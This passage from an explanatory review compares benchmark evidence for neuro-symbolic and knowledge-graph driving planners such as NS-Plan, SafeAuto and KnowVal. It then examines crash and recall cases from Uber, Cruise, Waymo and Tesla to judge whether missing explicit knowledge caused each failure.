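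The displacement error fell clearly, and the rules alone account for nearly all of the fall, but this error measures similarity to the human driver. The ablation's MomAD row matches MomAD's published scores to the last digit, which suggests that Wei and AbdAlmageed did not retrain MomAD, although they state that all versions had the same training settings. They trained NS-Plan for ten more passes over the training data when they added the rules, which may explain some of its gain.

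The gains are larger in harder tests. On a subset of turns, the collision rate fell from 0.32% to 0.07%. For six-second plans, the average collision rate over the last three seconds fell from 1.46% to 0.65%, or about 49 fewer colliding plans at each time step. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. However, no ablation covers these two tests, and Wei and AbdAlmageed credit the six-second result mainly to the vehicle model.

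#### Results in closed loop

NS-Plan also drove the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. It used its own camera detections, unlike the systems in most of the simulator studies of obstacles. Its driving score was 50.24, against 47.91 for MomAD, and its success rate was 21.82%, against 18.11%. That is 48 successful routes against about 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4). Wei and AbdAlmageed report no closed-loop run without the rules, so the test does not show what the rules contributed.

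The solver is much faster than the language model that drafts its rules. Clingo needs 2.46 ms per decision, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3 cm, whereas the ontology reasoners of the 2010s took 71 to 150 ms. Drafting the rules takes about 1 s, so in closed loop the language model renewed them only every 1.5 s, or every 21 m at 50 km/h. Between renewals, the solver still applied the fixed safety rules and the latest drafted rules to new detections. The delay therefore matters most for an unusual obstacle that needs its own rule, which is the case the language model is meant to handle.

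NS-Plan scored slightly lower than MomAD on comfort (49.51 against 51.20), which Wei and AbdAlmageed attribute to abrupt changes between decisions. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues give a reason to discount the figure. They found that, across eight models, Bench2Drive's comfort score rose with the time a vehicle spent standing still (r = 0.97), so a car that gets stuck less often may lose comfort points.

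### The best Bench2Drive scores

NS-Plan's 50.24 is far from the top of the benchmark. *KnowVal* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025; March 2026 version) compares its system with eleven others. The table adds NS-Plan to the leading entries. The "learned from" column names the driver whose recorded drives served as training examples.

| System | Learned from | Explicit knowledge during the drive | Driving score | Success rate |
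|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowVal, built on SimLingo | PDM-Lite | Retrieved clauses | 88.42 | 69.03% |
| SimLingo | PDM-Lite | None | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| ORION | Think2Drive | None | 77.74 | 54.62% |
| DiffusionDrive | PDM-Lite | None | 77.68 | 52.72% |
| NS-Plan | Think2Drive | Rules and a solver | 50.24 | 21.82% |

In that comparison, none of the leading systems ran executable rules. KnowVal looks up written driving rules, but most of its score comes from SimLingo, the vision-language model it is built on. Newer systems may have overtaken them since March.

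Rules did play a part in training SimLingo, which learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the true positions of all objects in CARLA. Think2Drive, by contrast, was trained by reinforcement learning. The choice of teacher is only one of many differences between these systems, so the table does not show how much it matters.

The benchmark also does little to test the supposed strength of hybrids, which is handling unfamiliar hazards. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the benchmark's official training set as 10,000 short clips covering 44 kinds of situation. The 220 test routes contain five examples of each kind, so a model trained on this set has already seen every type of hazard in the test. Fail2Drive, which replaces familiar obstacles with new ones, is a better test of the long tail.

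### Rule-based planners as rivals and teachers

Explicit rules have done best where a planner does not have to detect objects itself. In 2023, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues showed on nuPlan that a simple rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, beat learned planners in closed loop. PDM-Closed generates several candidate paths, checks each for safety and progress, scores those that remain and follows the best one. Because nuPlan's object tracks come close to oracle perception, this result is weak evidence of how well the planner would drive with ordinary detections.

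In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarize the later closed-loop evidence more cautiously. They describe rule-based planners as competitive with learned ones and complementary to them, but brittle and limited by their perception input. Their own work treats the two as teacher and student.

#### How a planner's calculation becomes training text

The simplest of their three teachers is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a formula for following another vehicle. It first computes a desired gap s* and then an acceleration:

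s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv ÷ (2√(ab))

acceleration = a × (1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s* ÷ s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, Δv the closing speed and s the actual gap. The remaining values are settings: a minimum gap s₀, a time gap T, a normal acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. Take the box that lies 45 m ahead of a car at its desired speed of 13.9 m/s, with s₀ = 1 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 3 m/s². The desired gap is

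1 + 20.9 + 45.5 = 67.4 m

and the acceleration is

1.5 × (1 − 1 − (67.4 ÷ 45)²) = −3.4 m/s²

The car brakes because the gap is 22 m shorter than it should be. The formula has no term for what the object is, so the car would brake just as hard for a plastic bag.

The second teacher, IDM-MOBIL, adds a rule for lane changes that considers how hard other drivers would have to brake, and the third is PDM-Closed. Gao and colleagues ran all three in simulated versions of 520 nuPlan scenarios and recorded their intermediate steps. A program then turned each record into a short text describing the scene, the active constraint, the candidate manoeuvres and the decision. For the box, the constraint would be the missing 22 m and the decision to brake. They then trained a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write this text from camera images before outputting the path.

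No planner runs in the vehicle afterwards. The trained model is therefore perception-driven, and the rules survive only as habits in its weights.

#### What the text adds

The table shows the average error over three seconds and the miss rate, which is the share of paths whose error exceeds a set threshold.

| Training material | Error, 3 cameras | Miss rate, 3 cameras | Error, 8 cameras | Miss rate, 8 cameras |
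|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Paths and short text | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Paths and detailed text | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

All versions learned from the same paths and differ only in the text, so the ablation isolates the text's effect. The short text, which gives the planner's decisions without the full reasoning, produces most of the gain.

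The weak point is the measure, because its reference path is the one the rule-based planner drove. A low error therefore shows only that the model imitates the planner well. The test is also open loop, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

They also did not compare the planner's text with explanations from another source, such as a language model's description of the scene, so any relevant text before the path might help. They argue that the reasoning is tied to the action because the same calculation produced both. That is true of the training examples, but the trained model generates its own text and path, and their results do not show how often the two agree.

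A three-camera model had an error of 3.60 m when it learned from IDM-MOBIL alone, 0.40 m with PDM-Closed alone and 0.26 m with the best teacher for each type of scenario. IDM-MOBIL has little ability to handle junctions, but it was among the more competitive teachers for sideways manoeuvres and static obstacles. A student inherits its teacher's gaps, and none of the three teachers accounts for an object's mass or stiffness.

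### Traffic rules with weights

*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Markov logic to check the actions that a language model proposes. GPT-4o converted the California Driver Handbook into logical rules, such as "a solid red light means no accelerating". A detector for lights and signs supplies the facts about the scene. *SafeAuto* adds the model's proposal as another fact, with a weighted rule that the proposal is right.

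The program then finds the most probable action. If the model proposes accelerating at a red light and the red-light rule has a higher weight than the rule supporting the proposal, the program rejects it and prompts the model again with the corrected action.

The SafeAuto paper tests its system on BDD-X, a set of driving videos with descriptions of what the car does, and on DriveLM, a set of questions about nuScenes scenes. The system also retrieves records of similar past drives, and the ablation measures the effect of this retrieval separately from that of the logic.

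| Version | Correct actions, BDD-X | Rule violations, BDD-X | Correct actions, DriveLM | Rule violations, DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.94% | 8.44% | 63.21% | 1.46% |
| With similar past drives | 91.00% | 5.90% | 74.01% | 1.03% |
| With past drives and Markov logic | 92.18% | 4.50% | 74.60% | 0.75% |

Markov logic added about one percentage point of accuracy and removed roughly a quarter of the remaining violations. Some of that reduction likely follows from the design, if the violations are counted against the same rules that the logic enforces. The corrections barely changed the car's motion. The error in predicted speed on BDD-X was 0.65 m/s and the path error on DriveLM was 0.84 m, both with and without the logic.

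The large gain came from retrieving similar past drives, and it depended on using explicit facts in the search. When the search used only video and control signals, accuracy on BDD-X was about 60%, slightly worse than with no retrieval. Adding 20 yes-or-no facts about the scene to the search raised accuracy to 91%. This is good evidence that explicit facts can help a system find relevant past drives. But eight of the 20 facts describe the car's own recent motion, such as "stopping", and the test question asks what the car is doing, so part of the gain may come from facts that hint at the answer.

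The other 12 facts concern traffic lights and signs, and the DriveLM version adds lane markings. None of them describes an object in the road, so SafeAuto's rules could not make a car brake for a box.

### Looking up driving knowledge

Retrieval systems pass relevant passages of existing text to a model, which avoids the work of writing rules in logic. *SafeDriveRAG* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2025) arranges traffic laws, driving guides and accident manuals in a graph that links text passages, images and the things they mention. Its tests used questions about accidents, rare situations and general road safety, and did not include path planning.

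Retrieval raised the average score of five small models by 4.73 points on accidents, 8.79 on rare situations and 14.57 on general safety. The gain was largest on general safety because those questions came from driving tests, and their answers tend to be in the manuals. Scores improved least on accident questions, which are closest to obstacle avoidance. Ye and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to long video inputs that left too little room for the retrieved text.

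The graph improved scores less than the retrieved text did. On a sample of the safety questions, ordinary text retrieval scored 60.18% and the graph version 62.07%, but the graph search took 19 times as long (884 s against 46 s for the whole sample).

#### From retrieved text to a path

KnowVal, by Xia and colleagues, goes further and uses retrieved text to choose a path. Its graph holds traffic laws, principles of defensive driving, ethical guidelines and drivers' experience from interviews. A program describes the detected scene in words, and a language model retrieves the 16 most relevant clauses in their original wording. The planner generates 20 candidate paths and predicts what would follow from each. A trained network, the value model, then rates every path against every clause, from −1 for a violation to 1 for compliance. The path's total is

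(s₁ + 0.7s₂ + 0.7²s₃ + … + 0.7¹⁵s₁₆) ÷ 3.32

where s₁ is the rating for the most relevant clause, and 3.32 is the sum of the weights.

A weighted sum can favor a path that commits a serious violation. Suppose the first clause recommends keeping up with traffic and the sixth requires slowing down for a pedestrian beside a puddle. A path that follows the first and violates the sixth scores (1 − 0.17) ÷ 3.32 = 0.25. A path that is neutral on the first and follows the sixth scores 0.17 ÷ 3.32 = 0.05. If the other clauses make no difference, KnowVal picks the path that splashes the pedestrian. A solver with ranked priorities, like the one in NS-Plan, would put the pedestrian first regardless of the clause's position in the list.

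Another language model, Qwen-VL-Max, produced the labels for the value model, with a manual check for obvious errors. According to the paper, 0 means that a clause is irrelevant to the path. But the instructions for the labelling model assign 1, the mark for perfect compliance, to clauses that do not apply to the scene. Irrelevant clauses would then raise the scores of all paths equally and shrink the differences between them.

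In closed loop on Bench2Drive, KnowVal raised SimLingo's driving score by 3.35 points and its success rate by 1.76 points, or about four more routes out of 220. A variant with heuristic rules scored 85.94, less than a point above SimLingo alone. On nuScenes, adding KnowVal to the end-to-end model GenAD reduced the collision rate from 0.43% to 0.33%, about six fewer colliding plans per time step, but increased displacement error from 0.91 m to 1.51 m. Xia and colleagues think the larger error means the system drives differently from a person, not worse, which open-loop data cannot confirm or rule out. On NAVSIM, KnowVal improved two planners by 2.8 and 1.2 points on a 100-point scale.

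These gains are fairly consistent across tests, but they include the effect of better perception, since KnowVal also adds a detector for unusual objects and a model that recognises settings such as tunnels. The detector could help with obstacles that ordinary class lists leave out. Xia and colleagues also note that standard scores do not penalise splashing a pedestrian or overtaking in a tunnel. A graph of laws and ethics could therefore improve such behaviour without raising any benchmark score.

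### When a relevant rule does not apply

Retrieved text can match a scene without applying to it. Liu and colleagues designed their advisory system to address this weakness, and they also measured how often it occurs. Their graph has 177 SWRL rules, 39 of which conclude that one road user poses a risk to another. They compared the rules that the reasoner fires in a scene with those that two retrieval methods find by searching the same rules for similar text. One method is modelled on KnowVal and the other on DriveReg, a system for looking up traffic regulations.

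The test used scenes from nuReasoning, a dataset of unusual driving situations. Only the risk information changed, while the camera images, the vision-language model and the path-generating network stayed the same. The collision score reflects how often the plan avoids collisions that would be the car's fault. The planning score combines the collision score with staying on the road, progress, comfort and similarity to a human driver.

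| Risk information | Retrieved risk rules that apply | Collision score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.22 | 61.55 |
| DriveReg-style, 5 rules | 12.58% | 87.27 | 62.53 |
| DriveReg-style, 16 rules | 4.04% | 87.14 | 62.49 |
| KnowVal-style, 5 rules | 11.11% | 86.88 | 62.01 |
| KnowVal-style, 16 rules | 8.05% | 87.53 | 62.88 |
| Rules that the reasoner fired | 100% by definition | 90.29 | 64.18 |

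At best, about one in eight retrieved risk rules applied, and for both methods the share was smaller with 16 rules than with five. The reasoner scores 100% by definition, because Liu and colleagues count a rule as applicable if the reasoner fired it.

The planning results are more informative. Compared with no risk information, the reasoner's output raised the collision score by 4.1 points, while retrieval raised it by 0.7 to 1.3. If each of the 387 test scenes counts as a hit or a miss, the 4.1-point gain is suggestive (p ≈ 0.1), and the reasoner's lead over the best retrieval method could be chance (p ≈ 0.3). A scene-by-scene comparison might give a clearer answer.

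An ablation suggests that which rules are selected matters more than how they are expressed. The collision score was 89.24 with only the reasoner's conclusions, such as which car endangers which, and 89.11 with only plain descriptions of the same fired rules.

In one case from the paper, such a rule helps with an obstacle the automated vehicle has not detected. A car ahead and to the right brakes hard because a pedestrian, hidden from the automated vehicle, is crossing in front of that car. Under one rule, unexplained braking implies a possible hidden road user, so the vehicle plans to brake hard. With KnowVal-style retrieval, the model receives general rules about pedestrians and chooses gentle braking.

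The approach depends heavily on correct facts. The 39 risk rules have ten conditions on average, and if ten independent facts are each right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues name missed detections and gaps in the rules as the main limits of their method. They do not state whether the objects in their test came from a detector or from annotations, so it is unclear how much the scores already reflect detection errors.

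### The same knowledge without a graph

Driving knowledge can also enter a model through its training data. In *WiseAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a small vision-language model to plan paths in CARLA, adding questions and answers about road scenes, risks and sensible actions to the training data. The closed-loop driving score rose from 62.46 when the model was trained on paths alone to 69.88 when all the questions were included. This gain is larger than those of NS-Plan and KnowVal, although the routes and baselines differ.

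Adding knowledge did not always reduce collisions. The first set of questions raised the model's vehicle collision rate from 2.35 to 5.60, and the rate fell to 1.43 only after questions about suggested actions and risks were added. Teaching the model the questions first and driving afterwards lowered its driving score to 52.30. The questions also came with new road images, so the knowledge in the answers may not explain the whole gain.

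The table sets the main comparisons side by side. For studies with a suitable ablation, the baseline is the version without the symbolic part.

| Study | Baseline | Perception | Test | Gain | Does an ablation isolate the symbolic part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and AbdAlmageed, nuScenes | MomAD | Own detections from cameras | Open loop | Error 0.60 → 0.49 m, collisions 0.09 → 0.07% | Yes, with one run per version |
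| Wei and AbdAlmageed, Bench2Drive | MomAD | Own detections from cameras | Closed loop | Driving score 47.91 → 50.24 | No |
| Gao and colleagues, Neuro-Symbolic Drive | Same model, trained on paths only | Simulated camera images | Open loop | Error 0.47 → 0.26 m | Yes, but only as training text |
| Zhang and colleagues, SafeAuto | Same system without Markov logic | Detector for lights and signs | Recorded drives | Correct actions 91.00 → 92.18% | Yes |
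| Ye and colleagues, SafeDriveRAG | Ordinary text retrieval | Images and videos | Questions only | Score 60.18 → 62.07% | Yes, for the graph |
| Xia and colleagues, KnowVal | SimLingo | Own detections, plus a detector for unusual objects | Closed loop | Driving score 85.07 → 88.42 | Partly, since the clauses act through a trained value model |
| Liu and colleagues | Same planner without risk information | Object data of unstated origin | Single five-second plans | Planning score 61.55 → 64.18 | Yes |
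| Zhang and colleagues, WiseAD | Same model, trained on paths only | Front camera | Closed loop | Driving score 62.46 → 69.88 | No symbolic part |

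## Crash and recall investigations: was knowledge what was missing?

Benchmarks contain only the hazards that their designers thought of. Crash investigations and safety recalls also record situations that developers overlooked or handled wrongly. In the United States, most of these records come from two agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and recommends improvements. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects and oversees recalls, in which the manufacturer must report the defect and its remedy. For automated vehicles, the remedy is usually a software update.

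None of these documents mentions a knowledge graph. They can establish what the sensors detected and what the software did next, but whether a graph would have prevented the event is a matter of judgement.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test vehicle that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling in the right lane at about 71 km/h. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

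| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
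| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian about 107 m away. The errors came from what the software assumed about each label it gave her, not from detection. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, it also ignored the object's earlier positions, as if a new object had appeared.

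These assumptions are symbolic knowledge, although Uber had built them into its software rather than a graph. A graph could store one of them as the triple (vehicle, travels along, its lane). The software therefore already contained knowledge about road users, and some of it was wrong in this woman's case.

The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that they did, because it trained its test drivers for such encounters. But adding this fact would not have helped, since the software never labelled the victim as a pedestrian. To help, a fact would have had to be about bicycles, which people sometimes push across a road, or unknown objects, which may be moving.

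Her earlier positions would have been enough without any such fact, because they showed something moving sideways towards the car's lane. The car was 74 m away 3.9 s before the impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s² per second, and within those limits the car needed about 42 m to stop.

A knowledge graph would have kept this history only if it attached all her positions to one node, as the system by Liu and colleagues would. A graph that created a new node for each new label would have repeated the error.

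The braking rules made the outcome worse. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 s before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. It then slowed only gradually, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have reduced this to about 28 km/h, ignoring the time that brakes take to build up force. Uber relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds, while her phone streamed a television show.

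Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. This is better evidence for a simple rule, to brake for people and cyclists in the car's path, than for detailed stored knowledge.

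After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than 4 s before the original impact and avoided the woman. But it also correctly labelled her as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the impact, so the simulation does not show what the new assumptions would have achieved without better perception.

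### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes.

Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent concluded the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact. The errors came after the impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the woman dropped out of the LiDAR's view and the software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, so the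 car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop on the spot.

A side camera still showed her feet and lower legs. According to Fox Business, the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her. The car also did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. If it had located itself correctly, it might have had no reason to drive on.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, but the system had wrongly classified this crash as one. A reasoner with the same rule and the same wrong classification would have moved the car too.

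A different rule might have prevented the dragging. If a person was directly ahead and disappears at the moment of an impact, the car should assume that the person is underneath and stay where it is. The robotaxi had both facts this rule needs, and the rule does not depend on the type of collision. The behaviour is also hard to learn from data, because recordings of people trapped under cars are rare. This case fits the argument for explicit rules particularly well, although a simpler default, staying put after any collision until someone has checked, would also have worked.

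California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, in part because, by the department's account, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

### A utility pole with a low damage score

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has recalled its software repeatedly. On 21 May 2024, one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. The car was carrying no passengers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed for 672 vehicles, lists four conditions for such a collision:

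- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car keep its distance.

Schlenoff's ontology and the bag-or-box proposals were meant to supply such a score. Waymo's fleet already used one, and it made a car less cautious towards a solid object. The "soft" entry for the garden gnome had the same effect in CARLA.

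The report does not explain why the score was low, and whether a knowledge graph would have helped depends on the reason. If the software had recognised a utility pole, a stored fact that such poles are rigid and fixed in the ground would have corrected the score. Stored facts would have confirmed the error if the software had mistaken the pole for a flexible plastic post, because they would have described that kind of post.

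Waymo improved its software's response to poles and added hard road edges around them to its map. The map change is a clear example of using explicit knowledge to fix a problem. It works even if perception misjudges the pole, but only for objects that stay in place.

### Gates, chains and moving hazards

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) counts seven such collisions that NHTSA had asked about and nine more that Waymo reported, none of which caused injuries. The last occurred on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out its final update.

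The report attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barriers or to how it responded to them, without separating the two. If no sensor registered a chain, a graph could help only if it contained knowledge about where chains hang. Two posts beside a car-park entrance, for instance, might have a chain between them. The posts also indicate the chain's exact position, unlike the ball, which suggests only that a child is somewhere nearby. But most pairs of posts have no chain between them, so the car would often hesitate unnecessarily.

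A later collision suggests that detection is not always enough. In November 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta slowed and steered left to avoid a fallen utility line hanging in its lane but still hit it at 12 mph (19 km/h), according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Most drivers know that a fallen line may be live and that they should stop well short of it. If the software had identified the object as a utility line, storing that knowledge could have led the car to stop instead of swerving.

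Another recall, of 444 Waymo vehicles in February 2024, involved software that could mispredict how a towed vehicle would move (Vehicle Safety Recalls, *Ads software error may cause crash*). A towed car follows the tow truck, whichever way the car is facing. A scene graph could express this with one relation, "is towed by", and a rule that predicts the car's path from the truck's. The perception system would still have to recognise that one vehicle is towing the other.

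### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit came to a flooded section that it could not safely cross. The software detected that the water might be impassable, so perception worked, but the car only slowed and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy. In the meantime, it kept its cars out of places and weather where faster roads were more likely to flood.

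The missing rule, to stop if the water ahead may be impassable, is harder to write than it seems. As with Elluswamy's puddle, someone has to choose a threshold, in this case how likely it must be that the water is impassable before a car stops on a fast road. Waymo's temporary answer relied on weather data and maps, which provide standing knowledge about when and where floods are likely.

### School buses and two conflicting priorities

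In many US states, including Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals end. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Atlanta passed in front of a stopped bus in September 2025 and turned left around it, close to children getting off. The agency opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December for 3,067 vehicles, explains one way its cars came to pass school buses. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited for a bus, its software could determine that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on.

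This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. The problem began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. The new predictions exposed a conflict between two sensible aims, staying stopped for a bus and clearing the way. Waymo's remedy changed their order of priority, so that staying stopped now comes first.

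If both aims had been written as explicit rules, a logical check like the one Ma and colleagues ran on traffic laws might have found in advance that the aims conflict whenever the priority vehicle is itself the school bus. The check would not have needed correct predictions, because it covers every combination of facts. It would not have worked if the aims existed only as learned preferences inside a network, and the recall report does not describe their form.

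The incidents continued after the new priority. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen by January 2026, none involving a collision, and that the NTSB opened an inquiry.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January, before any other vehicle did. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

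In this case, a person supplied the wrong fact, and a reasoner that accepted it would have permitted the same manoeuvre. A rule that a detected stop arm overrides the remote assistant's answer could have kept the car in place, but it would also prevent the assistant from correcting a false detection.

The NTSB's findings from March 2026 are preliminary. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency later added an incident from 25 March to the inquiry. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry began, which means 2027 or early 2028.

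NHTSA has begun to examine whether the recall worked. On 9 November 2026, it opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and said that most of the school-bus incidents happened after Waymo completed the software remedy in November 2025 (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six, but Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

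#### A child near a school

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and the child reported minor injuries. Waymo said the child had suddenly entered the road from behind an SUV, according to School Bus Fleet. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school.

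As in the ball-and-child example, children may be nearby, but here a map and the time of day are enough to suggest it. Whether such knowledge was missing depends on how fast the car was going and whether it had already slowed for the school.

### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes, the situation in the first section's traffic-cone example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April when cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

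According to the report, the software did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The remedy for the 3,871 vehicles improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones.

A rule that links cones to closed lanes addresses only the first cause, and it has to match how road crews place cones. The rule in the first section requires a cone in the lane, so if the cones stood along the line between two lanes, the rule would never fire and the graph would list the closed lane as open. A network trained on many construction zones might handle varied cone placement better. A knowledge graph is more useful for storing planned closures, which road authorities know about before any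 car arrives.

Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, for all 4,488 of its vehicles. One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that the cars are staying off freeways until Waymo has a final fix (2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

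The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that California's DMV had barred the cars from the state's freeways days earlier as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

### Driver assistance with cameras alone

Waymo's cars carry several types of sensor, while Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras. Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was dropping the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y. In July 2026, NHTSA was investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Full Self-Driving was on and sun glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras. The investigation covered about 3.2 million cars and had reached the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese outlet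 快科技, reports that the agency demanded material about an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us".

A graph of objects would probably not have helped in these crashes, because it omits whatever the cameras miss. Recording the state of the cameras might have helped, because a rule can slow the car and alert the driver when the software detects that glare has blinded a camera. Radar would address the missed objects more directly.

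### What kind of failure each case was

The table sorts the cases by cause. Several appear more than once because more than one thing went wrong.

| Cause | Cases | What a knowledge graph might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected | Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust; possibly some gates and chains | Little, beyond slowing the car when visibility is poor |
| Misclassified | Pedestrian in Tempe; type of impact in the Cruise crash; possibly the utility pole; bus signals on 12 January 2026; some construction zones | Helpful only if other facts can overrule the wrong one |
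| Wrong standing assumption | Uber's assumptions that unknown objects are stationary and that a new label means a new object | Nothing, if the graph contained the same assumptions |
| Missing rule or wrong priority | Flooded road; school buses; some freeway closures; crossing away from a crosswalk | The most, if perception supplies the right facts |
| Wrong prediction | Towed vehicle; the waiting car's effect on the school bus; path of the pedestrian in Tempe | Helpful where a relation such as "is towed by" determines the motion |

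The fourth row gives the best support for explicit knowledge, but three of its four cases also involved a perception or prediction error. The exception is the flooded road, where the software had detected the danger but responded wrongly. The third row suggests that being readable does not make explicit knowledge safe, since Uber's engineers could read their own assumptions and still did not correct them before the crash.

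The sorting is uncertain because the records often do not give a full cause. All five of Waymo's reports on poles, barriers, school buses, floods and construction zones leave the cause field blank or mark it "not reported". The causes in the table come from Waymo's descriptions of the defects, and Waymo has an interest in how it words them.

The cases are also a selected sample. Investigations begin with a crash, a complaint or a news report, so they do not record the poles that cars avoided or the floods they stopped for. Waymo appears so often partly because it runs a large driverless fleet, and its software may fail in different ways from other companies'. Measuring how often such failures occur requires crash rates for whole fleets.

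Hindsight is the larger problem, because once a car has dragged a pedestrian, it is easy to write a rule that would have stopped the car. To support a claim that a knowledge graph would have prevented these events, developers would have to finish the graph before looking at them. They would then replay recorded sensor data from the failures and from many uneventful drives, and count how often the graph stopped a car for no reason. The simulations of the Tempe crash come closest to such a replay, but Volvo and Uber each tested their own product on a crash they already knew about, and neither test included a knowledge graph.

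## What deployed vehicles and industrial trials show

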